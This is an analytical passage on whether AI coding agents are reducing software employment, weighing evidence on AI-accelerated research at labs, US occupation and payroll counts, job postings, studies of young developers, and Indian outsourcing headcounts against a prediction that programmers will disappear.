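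Cherny says that now that he no longer writes code, he spends more time talking to users and "figuring out what to build". He also feels responsible for the result: "You have to make sure it's safe." That responsibility is partly legal and commercial, since a customer who loses money wants to hold a person or a company to account. Better models would therefore not necessarily remove the need for a person or company to take responsibility.

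But the people who make the decisions and answer for them need not be programmers. In He and colleagues' data, AI raised managers' output by about 86%, more than that of any group of engineers, though the data included only 42 managers. Everyone on Cherny's team codes, including the finance staff. Cherny expects the title "software engineer" to start disappearing by the end of 2026 and "builder" to replace it.

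### A lasting bottleneck or the next thing to automate

AI companies are a good place to look for an answer because they have the newest models and the strongest reasons to automate their own work, but their evidence conflicts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that people remained involved even as some components became automated. A few weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

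Davidson (2026) thinks, in *Updates from METR report*, that a doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage of computing power could still slow things down later. The METR result deserves some caution because the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Google's position has also become less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress. The article describes this as AI helping scientists to build its successors, which would still leave the scientists with work to do.

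In one respect, AI research is also easier to automate than much commercial software development, because researchers can often measure whether a new model is better. A company replacing its billing system may take months to learn whether it chose the right design. Bottlenecks could therefore last longer in ordinary software firms than at Anthropic.

On the other hand, people who forecast AI's progress in coding have recently underestimated it. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. AI could plausibly take over much of the checking that people still do next, since tests can settle many questions about whether code works.

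Cherny said in February 2026 that engineers still have to understand the principles underneath the code, but that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter". Two years from then is February 2028, a month before the earliest of Mostaque's deadlines. People who no longer understood code could still try a program to see whether it did what they wanted, but they would have to trust AI to find faults that don't show when they try it.

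## Whether fewer people are employed to make software

More Americans made software for a living in May 2025 than in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The number of computer programmers, who mostly write code from other people's designs, fell by 31%. But the number of software developers, a far larger group, rose by 10%. These are the latest detailed counts, and they mostly cover the years when people used coding assistants, before more capable agents came out.

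### The two occupations

The counts below come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers. The 2022 figures are from *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023), the 2024 figures are from *National employment and wage data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, and the 2025 figures are from *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

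| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,534,790 | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +10.0% |
| Computer programmers | 132,740 | 109,870 | 92,230 | −30.5% |
| Both | 1,667,530 | 1,764,310 | 1,780,120 | +6.8% |
| Both, plus testers, web developers and web designers | 2,049,920 | 2,154,370 | 2,150,380 | +4.9% |

Some of the 40,510 people no longer counted as programmers probably have new job titles. In its *Computer Programmers* profile, the bureau expects companies to automate repetitive programming with AI and some of the more skilled tasks to move to software developers. But even if all 40,510 had become developers, more than 110,000 of the additional developers would have come from elsewhere.

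Programmers' average pay rose by only 2.3% in three years, compared with 11.4% for developers and 12.7% for all American workers. This suggests that employers wanted fewer programmers, and not only that programmers were leaving for better jobs. If too many had left, employers would have had to offer more to keep the rest. The comparison isn't perfect, because the average also falls when the best-paid programmers become developers.

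Total employment of developers, testers and web workers had stopped growing by 2025, when it was about 4,000 lower than a year earlier. The true change could have been larger, because each estimate combines six rounds of the survey over three years, and the 2024 and 2025 estimates share four of those rounds. Lemire is right, in *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026), that the US had more developers per head in 2025 than in 2021, but a sudden fall in 2025 would barely have shown up in these estimates yet.

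### The lowest number since 1980

In March 2025, *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted to its lowest* (Rogelberg, 2025) repeated a Washington Post finding that the United States had fewer computer programmers than at any time since 1980. The 12-month average number of programmers had fallen 27.5% in about two years. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Post that a jump in programmers' unemployment looked at least partly like "an early, visible labor market effect of AI".

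The finding comes from the Current Population Survey, which asks households about their work. Yearly figures from the same survey, published as *Employed full time* in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, show 422,000 full-time programmers in 2022, 325,000 in 2024 and 352,000 in 2025. The number recovered somewhat in 2025 after the low reported in the news.

The number of programmers had also been falling for a long time. The survey found 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000, and about four-fifths of the decline between 2000 and 2025 had happened by 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so it can't explain most of the decline, although it may have contributed to the steep drop afterwards.

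In 2025 the household survey counted nearly four times as many programmers as the employer survey did, probably because many people who call themselves programmers have employers who call them developers. The programmer count from either survey is therefore a poor test of Mostaque's prediction on its own.

### Why the official projections settle little

The bureau expects the number of developers to grow. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* profile projects 10% growth, from 1,717,800 jobs in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035. The 2025 number is higher than the employer survey's because it includes the self-employed. The bureau projects a 7.3% fall for computer programmers, according to *Software Developer Job Outlook*, a page on the data site WageDex that is based on the official tables.

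These projections are unreliable evidence against Mostaque's prediction. In its previous edition, the bureau projected that the country would lose 7,200 programmer jobs between 2024 and 2034. The employer survey then recorded a loss of 17,640 in a single year, more than twice the loss projected for the whole decade. The bureau's outlook for developers has also changed quickly, from 17% growth in the edition that Rogelberg cited in 2025 to 10% in the current one.

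The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will raise productivity about as fast as it has in the past, and that the economy will be at full employment in the final year. The bureau adjusts for new technologies only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. It says that if technology advances much faster than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Mostaque predicted that kind of advance, so a projection that assumes it won't happen isn't evidence against his prediction.

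The bureau also points out that past technologies have usually changed occupations gradually, which is a fair reason to doubt a five-year deadline. But that argument is based on history, and the 10% figure doesn't strengthen it.

### Payrolls and vacancies since the agents arrived

Industry payroll figures are more up to date. Computer systems design, the industry that builds and runs software for other companies, had 2,369,600 employees in March 2026 and 2,366,400 in July, according to FRED's *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services*. Before seasonal adjustment, FRED's count fell by 39,000 in September and rose by almost as much in October.

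Over a longer period, the industry shrank slightly, from 2,622,900 jobs in 2023 to 2,579,200 in 2025, a fall of 1.7%, according to FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, which includes the self-employed. Employment at software publishers was almost the same in both years. These counts also include salespeople and accountants, and leave out developers at banks and manufacturers. Only 29% of software developers work in computer systems design, where they hold roughly one job in five. Still, if coding agents had already eliminated a large share of software jobs, this industry would probably have shrunk noticeably in 2026.

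Vacancies have swung far more than employment. Postings for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in February 2022 at more than twice their level of two years earlier. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* found no other field with such a large boom and bust. Postings had been falling for nine months when ChatGPT came out, so something else must have started the slump.

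Software job postings on Indeed began to recover in 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, found that they rose by almost 15% after Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Measuring from the launch makes the recovery look stronger than it was, because software postings were still falling that month. They rose by only about 9% from 7 February 2025 to 1 May 2026, judging by two releases of FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, and were then still about 28% below their level of February 2020, before the pandemic.

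The recovery also favoured experienced people. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37% (many jobs belong to both groups). Fortune (2026) reported that by April more than 47% of software postings mentioned AI. The recovery may already be over, at least at technology companies. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) concluded in November that demand for engineers had stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide.

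Job postings don't measure how many people are employed. A company can stop advertising and keep all its staff, or advertise constantly because people keep leaving. Software postings fell by about two-thirds or more from their peak to early 2025, while the number of employed developers rose.

### Young developers

People looking for their first job depend on vacancies much more than people who already have a job. The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment among developers concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used records of millions of American workers from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. It found that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 peaked in late 2022 and was nearly 20% lower by July 2025, while the number of older developers continued to grow.

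That fall is a raw count, which could have many causes. To isolate the effect of AI, the economists sorted all occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with. In simplified form, their model of the number of young workers in firm f, exposure group q and month t is

exp(α_fq + β_ft + γ_qt).

The first term accounts for each firm's usual mix of jobs, and the second for anything that affects the whole firm in a given month, such as a lost customer or costlier loans. γ then measures how employment in the exposed jobs changed relative to the least exposed jobs at the same firm. The first version of the study found a relative fall of 13% for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles* reports a later figure of 16%, with gains of 6% to 12% for workers over 30 in the same occupations.

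Critics have three other explanations. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it expensive to finance projects that would pay off years later. Technology companies had also hired more people than they needed during the pandemic boom. And from 2022, US tax law no longer let companies deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. They had to spread the cost of domestic work over five years, with only a tenth deductible in the first. A company that spent its entire revenue of $1 million on developers in the US would have broken even, but it would have had a taxable profit of $900,000 and, at the 21% corporate rate, a tax bill of $189,000.

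The economists replied that their model already allows for shocks to each firm, and that the pattern remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. This is a good answer for exposed jobs in general, but much less convincing for developers. If higher interest rates led a company to cancel new software but keep its receptionists, the difference would appear in the model as an effect of AI exposure. Finding the same pattern in customer service doesn't show why young developers fared worse, since the two groups could have been affected by different things.

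The age pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. Workers leave the 22-to-25 group when they turn 26, which removes about a quarter of them each year if their ages are evenly spread. Employers have to keep hiring to maintain the group's size, so a hiring slump shows up there first, whatever its cause. Unemployment was also higher among recent graduates in general, at 5.6% for those aged 22 to 27 at the end of 2025, against 4.2% nationally, according to a New York Fed study cited by JBizNews.

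The timing is the biggest problem for the AI explanation. The fall began in late 2022, when few companies had an AI tool that could do a junior developer's work, and the assistants of the next two years raised output only moderately. AI probably did not start the fall, but it may well have prolonged it. Employers' recent preference for senior people fits that view, because agents are now best at the small, well-specified tasks that companies used to give to beginners.

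The recovery in vacancies could help separate these explanations, but Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic software work in July 2025, soon after the coding agents arrived, so tax relief might explain some of the American recovery. It can't explain why software's share of postings also rose in Canada, Britain and Australia, according to 中财网's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026), a Chinese report on Indeed's analysis. In October 2026 Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) still put the fall in young developers' employment at 20%. The article was probably repeating the older figure, though the decline may have levelled off.

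### India's outsourced coders

Mostaque's forecast that India's junior outsourced coders would be "gone" fell due in July 2025 at the latest, and it was wrong. The three best-known Indian outsourcing firms reported these headcounts in their quarterly results:

| Company | June 2023 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 615,000 | 613,000 | −0.4% |
| Infosys | 336,000 | 324,000 | −3.7% |
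| Wipro | 250,000 | 233,000 | −6.6% |

Together they lost about 2.6% of their staff in two years. The firms did not replace their juniors with senior staff, a change that would not show in these totals because they cover every grade. TCS took on 42,000 trainees in the year to March 2025, and Infosys hired 15,000 graduates. Across the industry, including the Indian offices of foreign companies, the trade body Nasscom estimated that employment grew by about 126,000 that year, to 5.8 million.

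He was closer to the truth about the direction of junior hiring. Infosys hired about 50,000 graduates in the year to March 2023 and only 11,900 the year after. But the drop began too soon for AI to have been the main cause. It followed a hiring boom and came while Western clients were cutting their budgets. Hiring then rose slightly as AI models improved, when he had expected it to fall.

TCS had almost as many employees in June 2025 as two years earlier, so the fall of a little more than 5% that Deccan Herald reported happened almost entirely from July 2025 onwards, after the deadline. This could be a late start to the decline Mostaque predicted. However, TCS's 2025 layoffs mainly affected middle and senior staff, while he had expected junior staff to go first.

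### What the job counts imply about demand

Estimating the elasticity of demand, e, from these figures and the formula for the change in jobs, A^(e − 1), requires assumptions about how much AI raised productivity and how employment would have changed without it. Suppose that AI made American developers and programmers 26% more productive between 2022 and 2025, as in the field trials by Cui and colleagues. Employment in the two occupations rose by 6.8%. If it would otherwise have stayed the same, then AI created jobs, and 1.26^(e − 1) = 1.068, which gives an e of about 1.3.

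But nobody knows how employment would have changed without AI. If it would have grown by 15%, AI left it about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been, and e is only about 0.7. If higher interest rates were holding employment down, AI must have been doing more to raise it, and e is higher. The 26% is also too high for the whole workforce, since many developers used AI little or not at all in those years. The job counts rule out a large net loss of jobs by May 2025, but they don't establish much else.

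Even a reliable estimate for those years might not hold for agents, which may meet some of the extra demand without a programmer. Payrolls in computer systems design stayed roughly steady through October 2026. This is mildly reassuring for programmers, but companies usually take more than a few months to reorganise their work around a new tool.
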